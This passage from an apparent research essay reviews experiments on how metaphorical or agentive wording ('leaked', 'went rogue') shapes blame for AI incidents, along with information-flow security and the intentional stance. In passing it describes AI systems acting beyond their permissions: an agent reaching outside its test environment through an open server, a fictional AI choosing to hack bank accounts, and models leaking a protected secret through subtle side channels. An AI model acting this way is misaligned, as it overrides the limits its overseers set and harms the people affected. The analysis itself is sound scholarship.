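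Each person ranked five policies. Scores ranged from 0 if the top two were both reforms to 2 if both were enforcement. In the largest experiment, the average score was 1.05 for "beast", 1.09 for "virus" and 1.10 for "problem". Steen and colleagues found no effect of the metaphor in any of the four experiments, with or without the supporting phrases.

They did find that people wanted more enforcement after reading either version of the crime report. In the second experiment, which asked about policies before and after the report, the average rose from 0.75 to 1.15. Reading the report may not have caused this rise, because the first question was about the country's top ten cities and the second was about Addison, and nobody answered both without reading a report in between.

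The researchers calculated that each of the first three experiments had less than a 30% chance of detecting a small effect, so their null results are weak evidence that the metaphor has no effect. The main evidence against an effect comes from the fourth experiment, which was large enough to have a good chance of detecting a small one.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that opinion about neighbourhood watch had changed. In their earlier survey, 35 people had rated it 59 on average, on a scale from 0 (pure reform) to 100 (pure enforcement). In a new survey of 242 people, the average was 37, so Thibodeau and Boroditsky reclassified it as a reform. They then combined a new experiment with part of Steen and colleagues' largest one, for a total of 876 readers. Under the new classification, 34.0% of "beast" readers and 29.6%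 of "virus" readers chose enforcement.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky had a reason to reclassify neighbourhood watch, but their result depends on that change. If the policy still counts as enforcement, the same 876 choices show the opposite pattern, with about 54% of "beast" readers and 61% of "virus" readers choosing enforcement. The gap is small even under the new classification. They found it statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would seldom produce it, after adjusting for characteristics such as politics and sex. When the two percentages are compared without those adjustments, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six.

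Their other new experiment avoids this difficulty and is the clearest evidence in the dispute. They offered 521 people only two unambiguous policies, more street patrols or better education. Among "beast" readers, 61.0% supported patrols, compared with 53.4% of "virus" readers. This gap was statistically significant, but less than half the size of the one among the students in 2011.

In their reply, Thibodeau and Boroditsky also dispute that "Crime is a problem" is neutral. In their survey of 248 people, the phrase made crime sound less severe than either metaphor did, and much more ordinary. If "problem" and "beast" had produced different answers, the difference in severity might have been the reason. This is a fair objection to the third version of the report, but it doesn't explain why Steen and colleagues found no difference between "beast" and "virus", which readers rated as about equally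 severe.

Christmann and Göhring (2016), in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, returned to the original question, which has people write their own suggestions. They analysed answers from 115 people, then left out the 30 who suggested enforcement and reform equally. Among the rest, 19 of 44 "beast" readers favoured enforcement, compared with 10 of 41 "virus" readers.

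The researchers call this a successful replication, which overstates the evidence. The result was significant on a test that looks only for a difference in the predicted direction, but not when they included the mixed answers, as the original researchers had done. German speakers also found "beast" a less apt metaphor for crime than "virus", so the two versions may not have worked equally well in German. The findings are compatible with the original effect, but the study was too small to resolve a dispute over a gap of a few percentage points.

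### The war against COVID-19

In the spring of 2020, many politicians described the pandemic as a war. Italy's prime minister spoke of people fighting "in the trenches of the hospitals". Critics feared that the metaphor would make citizens more willing to accept authoritarian government. Panzeri, Di Paola and Domaneschi tested this in Italy in June 2020, just after the lockdown ended, in *Does the COVID-19 war metaphor influence reasoning?* (2021).

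The study's 202 participants read six short texts on subjects such as a contact-tracing app, the distribution of a future vaccine and false news. About half read versions with four to six military expressions in each text, and the others read plain versions. After each text, all participants chose three of six statements, which came in opposing pairs. One pair contrasted suspending civil liberties temporarily with protecting them at all times. The researchers counted how many of each participant's 18 choices suited a country at war.

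The average was 3.37 for people who read the military versions and 3.04 for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups showed little support for warlike measures. Italians had also been hearing about trenches and weapons for months, so even those who read the plain texts had already met the metaphor. A few more military expressions made little difference to these readers, but the experiment did not measure the effect of what they had heard in the earlier months.

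Panzeri and colleagues then looked for groups that the metaphor might have influenced. Among those who read the military versions, people further to the right politically chose more warlike measures, and so did people who relied more on social media and independent news channels. Neither pattern appeared among those who read the plain versions. But this exploratory analysis examined ten characteristics without a firm prediction about which would matter, so the patterns are worth testing in another experiment.

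### The average effect

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies and gives more weight to the more precise ones. *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis, 2019) combined 91 studies of political texts, with 34,783 participants in all. Every study had to compare a metaphorical version of a text with a non-metaphorical one. This requirement excluded the original crime experiments but not the four by Steen and colleagues, one of whom was Burgers.

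To put the studies on a common scale, the researchers used Cohen's d:

d = (average with the metaphor − average without it) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much people within a group differ from one another. By convention, a d of about 0.2 or less is small and 0.8 is large. The average d across all 91 studies was 0.11. If we picked one reader from each group at random, the one who read the metaphor would hold the view closer to the metaphor about 53% of the time. If the metaphor had no effect, this would be 50%.

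This average combines two kinds of study with very different effects. In the 55 studies that used metaphorical words, such as a description of the euro crisis in which countries come "under fire", d was only 0.04. In the other 36, which the researchers call studies of metaphorical concepts, d was 0.22. The texts in these studies reflect a metaphor in what they cover, and may contain no metaphorical words. For example, a report on an election might treat it as a race by concentrating on who is ahead in the polls.

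The second figure is larger but harder to attribute to metaphor. A reporter who writes about the polls instead of the candidates' policies gives readers different facts, which could change their opinions even if nobody thought of the election as a race. Similarly, an incident report that discusses only the barrier, or only the model, may influence readers through what it omits, even if its wording is literal.

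Brugman and colleagues also found signs that published work exaggerates the effect. Journal studies had an average d of 0.13, compared with 0.05 for dissertations, conference papers and a book chapter, although this difference might be due to chance. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which can happen when small studies with weak results go unpublished. But one standard correction for missing studies left the average at 0.11.

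Metaphors also affected beliefs, such as who was to blame or how serious a threat was (0.29), more than attitudes, such as which policy to support (0.10). The researchers found no reliable effect on what people intended to do, and none of the studies they collected measured political behaviour itself.

The gap between two metaphors could be somewhat larger than the small effect of a metaphor compared with plain wording, because "beast" and "virus" may push readers in opposite directions. On the same scale, the gap was roughly 0.4 among the students in 2011 and slightly less than 0.2 in the two-policy experiment of 2015. The 2015 figure fits the meta-analysis much better.

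### Prices that climb and candles that topple

The crime experiments compare two metaphors for a threat. Two other lines of research compare wording that presents something as an agent with wording that doesn't, which is closer to the difference between "the model escaped" and "the data leaked".

Stock market commentators sometimes describe a share index as an agent that "climbs" or "fights its way back", and sometimes as an object that "drops like a stone" or "bounces". In *Metaphors and the Market*, Michael Morris and colleagues (2007) had people read commentary of both kinds and predict what prices would do next. Readers of the agent metaphors more strongly expected the trend to continue than readers of the object metaphors or of commentary without metaphors.

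Describing something as a climber, rather than as a falling stone, implies that it has a destination and will probably keep going. The readers apparently expected the same of a share index, even though an index has no goals. An agency metaphor can therefore change what people expect to happen next, as well as whom they blame for what has happened. Expecting a trend to continue is a poor guide to share prices, but it could be a good guide to a system whose behaviour really is goal-directed.

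Morris and colleagues also examined real market commentary and found that commentators used agent metaphors more for rising prices than for falling ones, especially when the rise was steady. Because the event influences the choice of metaphor outside the laboratory, a link between a metaphor and readers' opinions may be partly due to the event itself. The experiment is stronger evidence because the researchers chose the wording.

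The second line of research concerns grammar rather than metaphor. In *Subtle linguistic cues influence perceived blame and financial liability*, Caitlin Fausey and Lera Boroditsky (2010) described an accidental restaurant fire in two ways. In one version, a diner reaching for a burning napkin "toppled the candle", while in the other, "the candle toppled" as she reached for the napkin. People who read the first version blamed her more and thought she should pay about a third more towards the damage.

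In a second experiment, participants learned how much blame an independent panel had assigned to her, and then decided only how much she should pay. Those who read the agentive version still set a higher sum. The wording therefore affected both how much people blamed her and how much money they thought she owed, and its effect on the money did not depend entirely on its effect on blame.

Some of this effect is reasonable. Readers learn who caused the fire to spread from "She toppled the candle" but not from "the candle toppled", so a careful reader of the second version should be less sure that Mrs Smith did it. People may have been responding to the missing fact rather than to the wording.

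The third experiment makes this explanation less likely. It concerned the 2004 Super Bowl, where the singer Justin Timberlake exposed Janet Jackson's breast during a performance and later apologised for a "wardrobe malfunction". Many participants already knew about the incident, and some also watched the video, so they could see who had done what. Even so, participants who read that he tore the costume held him liable for about 53% more money than those who read that the costume tore.

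In these experiments the doer was a person, whom readers could blame and hold financially liable. When a headline makes an AI model the doer, it omits the people who ran the model. Only experiments with texts about AI can show whether readers then also overlook those people when judging blame and liability.

### When the wording matters

A metaphor should matter most to people who know little about the subject, because it helps them understand something unfamiliar. Steen and colleagues suggest that their participants may have known enough about crime to understand it without the metaphor of a beast or a virus. Christmann and Göhring mention another of their studies, on topics such as the refugee crisis in Germany, in which metaphors influenced only people with little prior knowledge.

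The evidence for this condition is mixed, however. Steen and colleagues also cite research in which the framing of an issue affected people only if they had some political knowledge. The Super Bowl experiment found an effect for an event people knew well, although it tested grammar, not metaphor.

A strong prior opinion also seems to protect people from a metaphor's influence, at least sometimes. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky combined five of their crime experiments, they found that the metaphor influenced Democrats and independents but had no consistent effect on Republicans, who favoured enforcement more to begin with. In the Italian study, by contrast, it was people on the right who seemed to respond to war metaphors. Panzeri and colleagues conclude that a metaphor persuades people whose outlook it already suits. The two results may be compatible, because people who have already made up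 their minds may be harder to influence than people who lean one way but have never thought about the specific issue, such as contact-tracing apps.

Many researchers expect a metaphor to have more effect if it runs through the whole text. *How viruses and beasts affect our opinions (or not)* (2015) assumes that an extended metaphor may be deliberate and so could change opinions. In the meta-analysis, metaphorical concepts had more effect than metaphorical words, which appears to support this expectation, but those studies also differed in content. But in a direct comparison in 2011, the gap between "beast" and "virus" was almost the same whether the report contained several metaphorical phrases or one word, and Steen and colleagues also found that supporting phrases made no difference.

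A metaphor's position may matter more than how often it appears. In another of the 2011 experiments, Thibodeau and Boroditsky asked people which aspect of Addison they would investigate further. When the metaphor was in the first sentence, 40% of "beast" readers chose the police or the prisons, compared with 22% of "virus" readers. When the researchers moved the same sentence to the end, the difference disappeared, even though readers had just seen it. Their explanation is that a metaphor guides how people interpret the text that follows it, so one at the end has no effect. Each version of the experiment had fewer than 200 participants, so the finding needs to be replicated. If it holds, a metaphor or a correction will influence readers more in a headline than in the last paragraph.

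## Does the wording change how people judge AI systems?

Other researchers have since replicated the candle experiment, but it tested how people judge a person, and many readers doubt that an AI system can deserve blame at all. Several teams have therefore run experiments with texts about AI. Their results seem to conflict, partly because some teams changed only the wording of a story, while others also changed its events.

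### Changing the words and changing the facts

"The waiter dropped the tray" and "The tray slipped from the waiter's hands" can describe the same accident. "A guest tripped the waiter, who dropped the tray" adds an event. It is reasonable to blame the waiter less after learning about the guest, but a reader who blames him less because the tray "slipped" is responding only to the writer's choice of verb.

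An experiment on wording has to keep the facts the same. If the readers of two versions then disagree, the wording has influenced at least some of them, though it should not matter. An experiment that changes the facts can show which facts people care about, but even a large effect would not show that headlines mislead anyone.

In practice it is hard to change one without the other. One check is whether both versions could be true of the same event. Even if they could, one version may include a detail the other omits, as in the candle experiment.

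### Moving responsibility between the system and people

In October 2018 the auction house Christie's sold a portrait called *Edmond de Belamy* for $432,500, more than 40 times its estimate. The French art collective Obvious had made it with a program trained on old paintings. Christie's described the portrait as "not the product of a human mind", although people at Obvious had selected and printed it. They had apparently also adapted code posted online by Robbie Barrat, a 19-year-old programmer who received none of the money.

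*Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) describes two studies based on this case. In the first, people who saw an AI system as more human-like also held it more responsible for a picture, but this was only a correlation. In the second, the researchers assigned about 320 people to one of two stories, which described the AI either as a tool that a human artist used or as an artist itself. The picture either sold at a prestigious auction or broke copyright law and led to a fine.

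Participants who read about an AI artist held the system more responsible than participants who read about a tool did. They also held the "technologist" who had created the learning algorithm more responsible, and the human artist less responsible. When they divided $400,000 of prize money or fines among the people involved, they again assigned less to the artist and more to the technologist. Epstein and colleagues found no sign that these differences depended on whether the outcome was good or bad.

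The paper reports the wrong p-value for the AI system, though its conclusion still holds. A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. The paper gives a p-value of 0.0004 and a t-value of 2.59, which compares the size of the difference with the uncertainty around it. With this many participants, a t-value of 2.59 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.01, or 0.005 if the test looks for a difference in only one direction. The paper also gives 0.0004 for the human artist, where it does match the t-value, so somebody may have copied it into the wrong sentence.

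If the two groups were about equal in size, the t-values imply a Cohen's d of roughly 0.3 for the system and slightly more for the artist and the technologist. These effects are several times as large as the average effect of metaphorical words in political texts. But wording alone may not explain them, because the AI artist in the stories also acted independently, while the tool did what a person made it do. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest that later studies separate the effect of wording from that of behaviour.

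The result is also some evidence against the claim that words like "rogue" excuse the makers of AI. The technologist is most like a developer, and the artist is most like a user of the developer's product. Describing the system as an agent led people to assign less responsibility to the user and more to the developer. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI was both developer and user, since it had built the models and was running the test, so it is hard to say whether the wording would have made people hold the company more or less responsible.

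Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, used two stories whose events were much more similar. In both, a language model called Dr. A.I. recommends a dangerous home cure for a cold. Several people go to hospital, one dies, and families prepare to sue the company, Health A.I. In the agentive version, Dr. A.I. "tried to provide" good advice based on what it "knew", and "made an error" when it recommended the cure. The other version mentions what the company designed Dr. A.I. to do and describes the recommendation as something the system generated.

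Petersen and Almor recruited 157 students at the University of South Carolina and excluded 35 who did not finish or could not recall the story properly, leaving 122. The students rated how responsible the AI, the company and the patients were on a scale from 1 to 100. Average ratings of the AI were almost identical, at 49.9 for the agentive version and 49.1 for the other. Under both versions, students held the company most responsible, with an average rating of about 70.

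The effect of the wording appeared only when Petersen and Almor accounted for how much experience with AI the students reported having. Students with little experience held the AI more responsible after reading the agentive version, while those with more experience did not. The researchers had predicted this, reasoning that people would take their idea of how a system works from the wording only if they didn't already have one.

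Two earlier studies by Tobias Kopp and colleagues had similar results. Factory workers saw a robot as more human-like if they read that "Paul" waited patiently during the lunch break than if they read that "UR-5" was in idle mode. Technology students showed no such difference. But the two studies used somewhat different methods, so experience may not explain why the results differed.

The evidence from Dr. A.I. is also weak. Half of the students rated their experience at 10 or less out of 100, and the average was about 20, so most of the "experienced" students were not experts. The students also rated their experience after reading the story, which could have affected their ratings. The p-value for the difference between more and less experienced students was 0.032, which is not strong evidence from a sample of this size.

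The two versions also differ in more than grammar, because only the agentive one calls the recommendation an error. A reader might reasonably hold a system more responsible for making an error than for generating a recommendation. Both versions use the name "Dr. A.I.", which already makes the system sound like a person and could have reduced the difference between them.

Petersen and Almor also conclude that agentive wording made students hold the company less responsible. If correct, this would directly support the claim that such wording excuses makers. However, the company's average responsibility rating was higher among students who read the agentive version (72.1) than among the others (69.3). Petersen and Almor relied on a statistical model instead of averages, which describe these ratings poorly because many students chose exactly 0, 50 or 100.

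The model does not clearly support their conclusion either. Its estimate for the wording is negative for both the AI (z = −1.86) and the company (z = −2.01), but they interpret the first as more responsibility under agentive wording and the second as less. Both interpretations can be right only if the two analyses coded the versions in opposite ways, which would be unusual. If the interpretation for the AI is right and the coding was the same, students with little experience also held the company more responsible under agentive wording, and only more experienced students held it less responsible. The finding about the company therefore needs a new test before anyone relies on it.

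The ratings of the AI are also hard to interpret. Sixteen students gave the AI a 0 and 11 gave it a 100. Some may have taken "responsible" to mean having caused the outcome, while others took it to mean deserving blame. A student who thought that Dr. A.I. had caused a death but could not deserve blame for it could not express this on a single scale.

### Opinions about AI in general

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports another experiment, which tested whether human-like wording changes people's general views about AI. Between January and May 2026, the researchers recruited Americans with no background in computer science. Some read about large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and others read about recommendation systems, which suggest films or products. For each subject, the researchers made two versions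 of the same three articles, one with anthropomorphic language and one without, each seven or eight pages long. For example, the anthropomorphic version says that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other says that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

A separate group read alarming articles about the dangers of AI. After Hou and colleagues excluded people who failed a reading test, 815 participants remained, including 97 in this group. Everyone answered questions before and after reading. To measure views on responsibility, the researchers described short cases, such as a restaurant's chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours, and asked participants to rank the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system from most to least responsible. Participants also said how much they agreed with statements about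 humans losing control of AI.

Hou and colleagues analysed the answers with Bayes factors, which measure how much better the results fit one hypothesis than another:

Bayes factor for no effect = P(results, if wording has no effect) / P(results, if wording has an effect)

A factor of 7 means that the results are seven times as probable if wording has no effect as if it has one. The researchers treated factors between one third and 3 as inconclusive. With both subjects combined, 12 of the 13 measures favoured no effect. The factors were about 7 for the AI system's responsibility and for loss of control, and about 6 for the developer's responsibility. In every group, before and after reading, the AI system came last in the average ranking of who was responsible.

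The evidence for no effect is weaker for language models alone. The factors for loss of control (1.9) and the AI system's responsibility (2.8) are inconclusive, but the factor for the developer's responsibility (4.9) favours no effect.

Bayes factors also depend on how large an effect the researchers consider plausible. Hou and colleagues used one eighth of the width of each answer scale as a small but meaningful effect. The evidence favoured no effect in 17 of the 26 separate comparisons for language models and recommendation systems, but in only five when the researchers halved the plausible size. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a large immediate effect, but it could have missed an effect as small as those in the recent crime studies.

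Reading the alarming articles in a single session changed some opinions. Readers took a more negative view of AI's effect on society (Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change) and became less confident that testing could make AI safe. The result for loss of control, which the articles discussed at length, was inconclusive.

One reason may be that participants rated different statements about control before and after reading. The first set was mild, such as that AI systems can influence people's opinions, while the second was much stronger, such as that humans may no longer be able to turn advanced AI off. Average agreement fell in every group, but by only 0.14 points on the five-point scale among readers of the alarming articles, compared with 0.29 and 0.41 in the two language model groups and about 0.7 in the two recommendation system groups. This suggests that the alarming articles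 made people more worried about control than the other texts did, and that the change to stronger statements hid the effect. It also suggests that the kind of AI people read about mattered more than whether the text described it in human terms.

In the non-anthropomorphic versions of the articles on recommendation systems, Hou and colleagues often described a company as acting instead of the system. For example, "They power your everyday experiences" became a sentence about systems that "companies use" to influence what people buy. This is very close to what critics of agentive headlines recommend. If naming the company had a strong effect, readers of these versions should have held developers more responsible than readers of the anthropomorphic versions did. The Bayes factor of 3.6 favours no effect, though only moderately.

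But the cases participants judged were unrelated to the articles. Someone might read that Netflix uses an algorithm to recommend films and then have to rank the people involved in a restaurant chatbot's mistake. Hou and colleagues therefore tested whether a way of talking about AI carries over to new cases, not whether the wording of an incident report changes how readers judge that incident. The phrase "going rogue" appears only once in the anthropomorphic articles on language models, in a sentence about a hypothetical superintelligence, so we can learn little from the experiment about headlines that apply the phrase to a real event.

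Hou and colleagues also tested whether people pick up anthropomorphic language from what they read, by asking them to describe a conversation with a chatbot before and after reading. They report strong evidence that readers of the alarming articles used more such language afterwards, but the Bayes factor was 2.7, which is inconclusive by their own standard. For the two versions about language models, the evidence favoured no difference in what people wrote.

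Anthropomorphic wording also made little overall difference to which AI products people said they would trust. *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024) showed 954 people eight pairs of invented AI products, with one product in each pair described in anthropomorphic terms, and asked which they would trust. When people chose for themselves, they picked the anthropomorphic description 51% of the time, which is not reliably different from an even split. People favored one kind of description for some pairs, but a pattern in one study often disappeared in the next. Nanna Inie and Emily Bender, who worked on the experiment, both advise writers to avoid anthropomorphic language, so they had no reason to want this result. The experiment measured trust, so wording might still affect whom people blame when a product fails.

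In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable*, Dorsch and Deroy (2025) gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI, then asked them about three situations involving AI that assists drivers. Average blame for the AI was nearly the same in both groups, at 3.50 with "trustworthy" and 3.52 with "reliable" on a five-point scale. People who had read about trustworthy AI were more likely to agree that such systems care about human well-being, but they may have been repeating what they had just read, since their guidelines said that trustworthy AI "should care about ethical norms".

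Metaphors can affect how people judge a system after using it. In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020) had 260 people plan a trip with what they thought was a chatbot. A hidden person, who did not know which metaphor each user had seen, typed the replies. Users rated the system as easier to use, and were more willing to use it again, when the metaphor suggested low competence, such as a toddler, than when it suggested high competence, such as a shrewd executive. Khadpe and colleagues argue that the same service looks better to people who expected less. They did not ask who would be responsible if the trip went wrong.

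### Who chose the means

People's judgements change far more when the story changes than when only the wording does. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports experiments in which people read about an AI system that hacks hundreds of accounts at a fictional bank. In one version, the user tells the AI to raise money by breaking into the accounts. In another, he only asks it to "generate money quickly", and the AI chooses to hack the bank. In the last, he mentions that he wants funds for a political campaign, and the AI decides to seek money because money could increase its own influence.

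Between 52 and 56 people read each version. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated how much Brown and the AI had each caused the losses and how much each deserved blame.

| Who chose what | Cause: AI | Cause: human | Blame: AI | Blame: human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The human chose the goal and the means | 62 | 82 | 47 | 87 |
| The human chose the goal, the AI chose the means | 80 | 51 | 74 | 50 |
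| The AI chose the goal and the means | 78 | 48 | 73 | 49 |

People rated the AI 20 points below Brown as a cause when he chose the means, and 29 points above him when the AI chose them. Carro and Lagnado report recruiting 159 people for this study but analysing 162, so one of the numbers must be wrong, though such a small error could hardly account for such large differences.

Ordering a burglary is quite different from asking for money and getting stolen goods. A court would want to know which Brown did, and so would an engineer deciding how to prevent a repetition. These readers were responding to that difference in the facts, not to a difference in wording, so the shift in their ratings is not evidence that the metaphor in an agentive headline misleads people.

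The wording changed along with the facts, however. Brown is "malicious" when he orders the hack and just a "user" when he does not. When the AI chooses the means, the story describes it as taking "the initiative" and deciding "autonomously". Some of the shift in people's judgments may come from these phrases. To find out how much, researchers would have to describe the AI's choice in dry terms to one group and in vivid terms to another.

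Results from the last version hint that vivid terms may add little. It describes the AI as "power-seeking", a term very close to "rogue", and the AI also chooses its own goal. Yet people blamed the AI no more than when it had chosen only the means. They also rated Brown at 48 as a cause, although he had only talked about his plans.

In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles of the human and the AI, so that an AI asked a human to generate money and the human decided to hack the bank. People rated the human at about 92 as a cause, compared with 80 for the AI when it had made the same decision. They were willing to see the AI as the main cause, but they held a human more responsible for the same act.

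The experiment most relevant to the companies added the AI's developer to the story. In the version where Brown ordered the hack, the developer had found in testing that the system could attack banks but released it anyway to beat competitors. In the version where the AI chose the hack, the developer had skipped the tests. People judged that the developer had caused the losses about as much as Brown had in the first version, and about as much as the AI had in the second.

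Adding the developer hardly changed the AI's ratings but lowered Brown's, most clearly when he had not ordered the hack. People could see the AI as an important cause and still hold the developer responsible, so they were not dividing a fixed amount of responsibility between the two. This counts against the view that describing an AI system as an agent automatically excuses the company behind it. A report can also protect a company by leaving out what the company did, such as skipping tests.

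Describing an AI system as separate parts may not direct attention back to people. In their final experiment, Carro and Lagnado divided the AI into a language model, which planned the hack, and an "agentic tool", which carried it out. When the AI had chosen the means, people rated the language model at 69 and the tool at 78 as causes. They rated Brown at 25, compared with 51 in the earlier study, where the AI was a single system. The two studies had different participants, and the new story contained more detail about what the software did. Still, the lower rating for Brown suggests that readers may just hold more pieces of software responsible.

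All these participants had a full account of who chose what. A person who sees only a headline has to guess, and the wording may determine the guess. Someone who reads that a model "went rogue" will probably assume that the model chose the means, which was true in the incidents of 2026. Someone who reads that Gemini "broke out" will assume that it got past a barrier, which was probably false. If wording changes what people believe happened, it could have effects as large as those in the table. Experiments that give both groups all the facts are unlikely to detect such effects.

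### Leaks compared with rogues

Nearly all of these experiments compare human-like wording with plainer wording, or one story with another, and none compares a container metaphor with an agency metaphor. Khadpe and colleagues compared metaphors, but mostly ones that presented the system as different kinds of person. The experiments therefore provide no direct evidence that readers blame whoever built the barrier when they read about a "leak", or blame the model when it is called "rogue". Both are reasonable predictions from what the words imply. The crime studies tested a similar prediction about describing crime as a beast or a virus, and the effect was smaller in the larger experiments.

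A direct test could give every reader the same facts about one incident, such as a model sending requests through a connection somebody had left open. One group would read that the requests "leaked" out, another that the model "went rogue", and a third would read a plain account. "Escaped" would need its own group because it combines both metaphors. The researchers would have to ask separately who caused the damage, who deserves blame, who should pay for it and what should change. They should also ask readers what they think happened, since a reader who believes the model broke through a security barrier is judging a different incident from one who understands that the connection was open.

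If the effect were as small as the average in the studies of political metaphors (a Cohen's d of 0.11), such a test would need about 1,300 readers for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Petersen and Almor had about 60 for each version.

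## Can the metaphors be separated from technical claims?

A direct experiment on "leaked" and "went rogue" would need a plain account of the same incident for comparison. Writing one requires stating what each metaphor claims without using the metaphor. Computer scientists have precisely defined both "nothing leaks" and "it is after something", mostly for other purposes. Their definitions cover much, but not all, of what the metaphors convey.

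### An exact version of "nothing leaks"

In 1982 the computer scientists Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced a property called noninterference. *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (Rushby, 1992) explains it in terms of security domains, which can be users, programs or whole networks. Domain A does not interfere with domain B if nothing A does can affect what B later observes.

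To check this, take a record of everything that every domain did, delete A's actions, and run the system again from the start. A does not interfere with B if, for every possible record,

what B observes with A's actions = what B observes without them

In the furniture shop whose pricing test went wrong overnight, A is the AI agent and B is the supplier. The agent interfered, because every wardrobe the supplier sells now costs one euro and would have kept its normal price without the agent's actions. We can conclude this without knowing what the agent wanted, or even whether there was a wall. Rushby sees an advantage in such a policy because it specifies only what must not happen and leaves the mechanism open. Older policies specified who could read or write which files, and a perverse design could comply with them and still defeat their purpose.

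Few useful systems meet this standard completely. Smith's *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* gives the example of a password checker, which reveals that a guess is not the password when it rejects it. An election must likewise publish a tally that depends on secret votes. An AI agent that could not affect anything outside its sandbox would be as impractical as Lampson's totally isolated program.

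Rushby's report therefore deals mainly with a weaker rule, under which A may affect B only through named intermediaries. In its main example, messages arrive at a controller in plain text. Their contents must go through an encryption device, and their addresses go through a bypass so that the network can read them. Nothing may reach the network by any other route.

The shop could have adopted a similar rule, that the agent may affect the outside world only through the download server. Everything the agent did that night would have complied. Rushby treats specifying what the intermediaries must do as a separate problem, and this was the shop's only problem, because its server forwarded requests to any address. By this rule nothing leaked, and the engineer should check what the server was set up to forward.

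Exact rules are easy to get wrong. Goguen and Meseguer later recognised that their first method for handling intermediaries was incorrect, and Rushby argues that a theorem in a later treatment was also wrong. But people could find these errors because the claims were exact. An error in the statement that a test environment is "sealed off" is much harder to find.

### How much gets out

If some influence is unavoidable, engineers can try to limit it. They measure information in bits, and one bit settles a question that has two equally likely answers. Smith starts from a simple equation:

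initial uncertainty = information leaked + remaining uncertainty

Suppose a secret number is 32 bits long and a program prints the last five. An observer learns those five bits and remains uncertain about the other 27. The equation 32 − 5 = 27 treats information like oil in a tank, where whatever has not leaked is still inside. The comparison fails for the owner, who still has all 32 bits after the leak.

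The most that a program can leak in one run depends on how many different outputs it can produce. Biondi, Enescu and colleagues, in *Scalable Approximation of Quantitative Information Flow in Programs*, use this rule to estimate the leakage from Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software that let strangers read parts of a server's memory. For an AI system that can only reply with one of eight fixed answers, the limit is

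log2 8 = 3 bits per query

The limit is the same whether the system is working properly, broken or trying to leak a secret. Thinking about containers is attractive mainly because the limit applies whether or not the system has aims.

The limit depends on counting every output that an observer can distinguish. If the system can also reply quickly or slowly, there are 16 possible responses and the limit rises from three bits to four. The bits also add up over repeated queries. Ten queries at three bits each could reveal 30 bits, enough to identify any nine-digit number.

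Average leakage can also make a program look safer than it is, as Smith shows with two programs that handle a random 16-bit secret. Program A prints the whole secret if it is divisible by eight, and otherwise prints 1. Program B always prints the last three bits. A leaks less on average, about 2.2 bits compared with B's three, but it reveals the entire secret one time in eight. Someone who has seen B's output has only one chance in 8,192 of guessing the rest. Smith proposes measuring the chance of guessing the secret in one try. By that measure, A leaks about 13 bits and B still leaks three.

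No count of bits measures harm, however. Three bits are enough to tell a burglar which of eight houses is empty.

Text that looks harmless can also reveal information. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) told eight models to keep a number secret. All eight refused to reveal it when asked directly. Yet their answers to ordinary, unrelated requests varied slightly with the number, and a program trained on such answers could often recover a short secret. More capable models generally leaked more.

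The researchers link the leakage to a tendency to avoid the protected value, so that its absence gives information away. A person checking the answers one at a time would probably find nothing wrong, because the pattern appears only when many answers are compared. "Leak" is a good word for this because the finding doesn't require the models to want to reveal the secret.

### Treating a system as if it wanted something

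The philosopher Daniel Dennett made the best-known attempt to justify talk of goals. People can predict what a thing will do from the laws of physics and what it is made of, which Dennett calls the physical stance. They can also treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires and predict that it will do whatever serves those desires, which he calls the intentional stance. Someone who adopts the intentional stance only has to believe that this way of predicting works, not that the thing has a mind.

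Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, discuss three of Dennett's examples. A falling stone could be said to want to reach the ground, but unlike Newton's laws, that doesn't explain why a thrown stone follows a curve. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if the room is cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are about equally simple. The third example is a game-playing computer, for which they use the go program AlphaGo. A mechanical description of its move-choosing network would consist mostly of a huge list of numbers, but "it wants to win" is short and predicts a good deal. The network can play well without looking ahead, so the intentional stance can be useful even for a system that only reacts to the current board.

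Orseau and colleagues turn the choice between stances into a calculation. A "device" is a rule that turns inputs into outputs. An "agent" is a goal, together with the assumption that the system mostly takes the best steps towards it. Each description gives the observed behaviour some probability. If an observer considers the two equally likely beforehand, then

P(agent, given the behaviour) = P(behaviour, if agent) / [P(behaviour, if agent) + P(behaviour, if device)]

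They tested this on a triangle that moved around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the result favoured the agent description by about 940 to 1. The result strongly favoured the device description when the triangle ran in circles, and also favoured it when the triangle followed the walls. The rule "turn when there is a wall in front" predicted the wall-following better, even though an onlooker might say that the triangle wanted to avoid walls.

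### Ten moves of the goal

Such evidence can build up quickly, as an invented example shows. A system stands where four paths meet, and an experimenter places a goal at the end of one. The experimenter moves the goal among the paths ten times, and the system finds it each time.

A device that ignores the goal has a 0.25 chance of choosing the right path. Suppose that an agent pursuing the goal, which makes occasional mistakes, has a 0.9 chance. Each success then favours the agent by 0.9/0.25, or 3.6, and ten successes favour it by

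3.6^10 ≈ 366,000 to 1

An observer who began with even odds would now be almost certain that the system was an agent, while one who began at one in a million would put the chance at about 27%.

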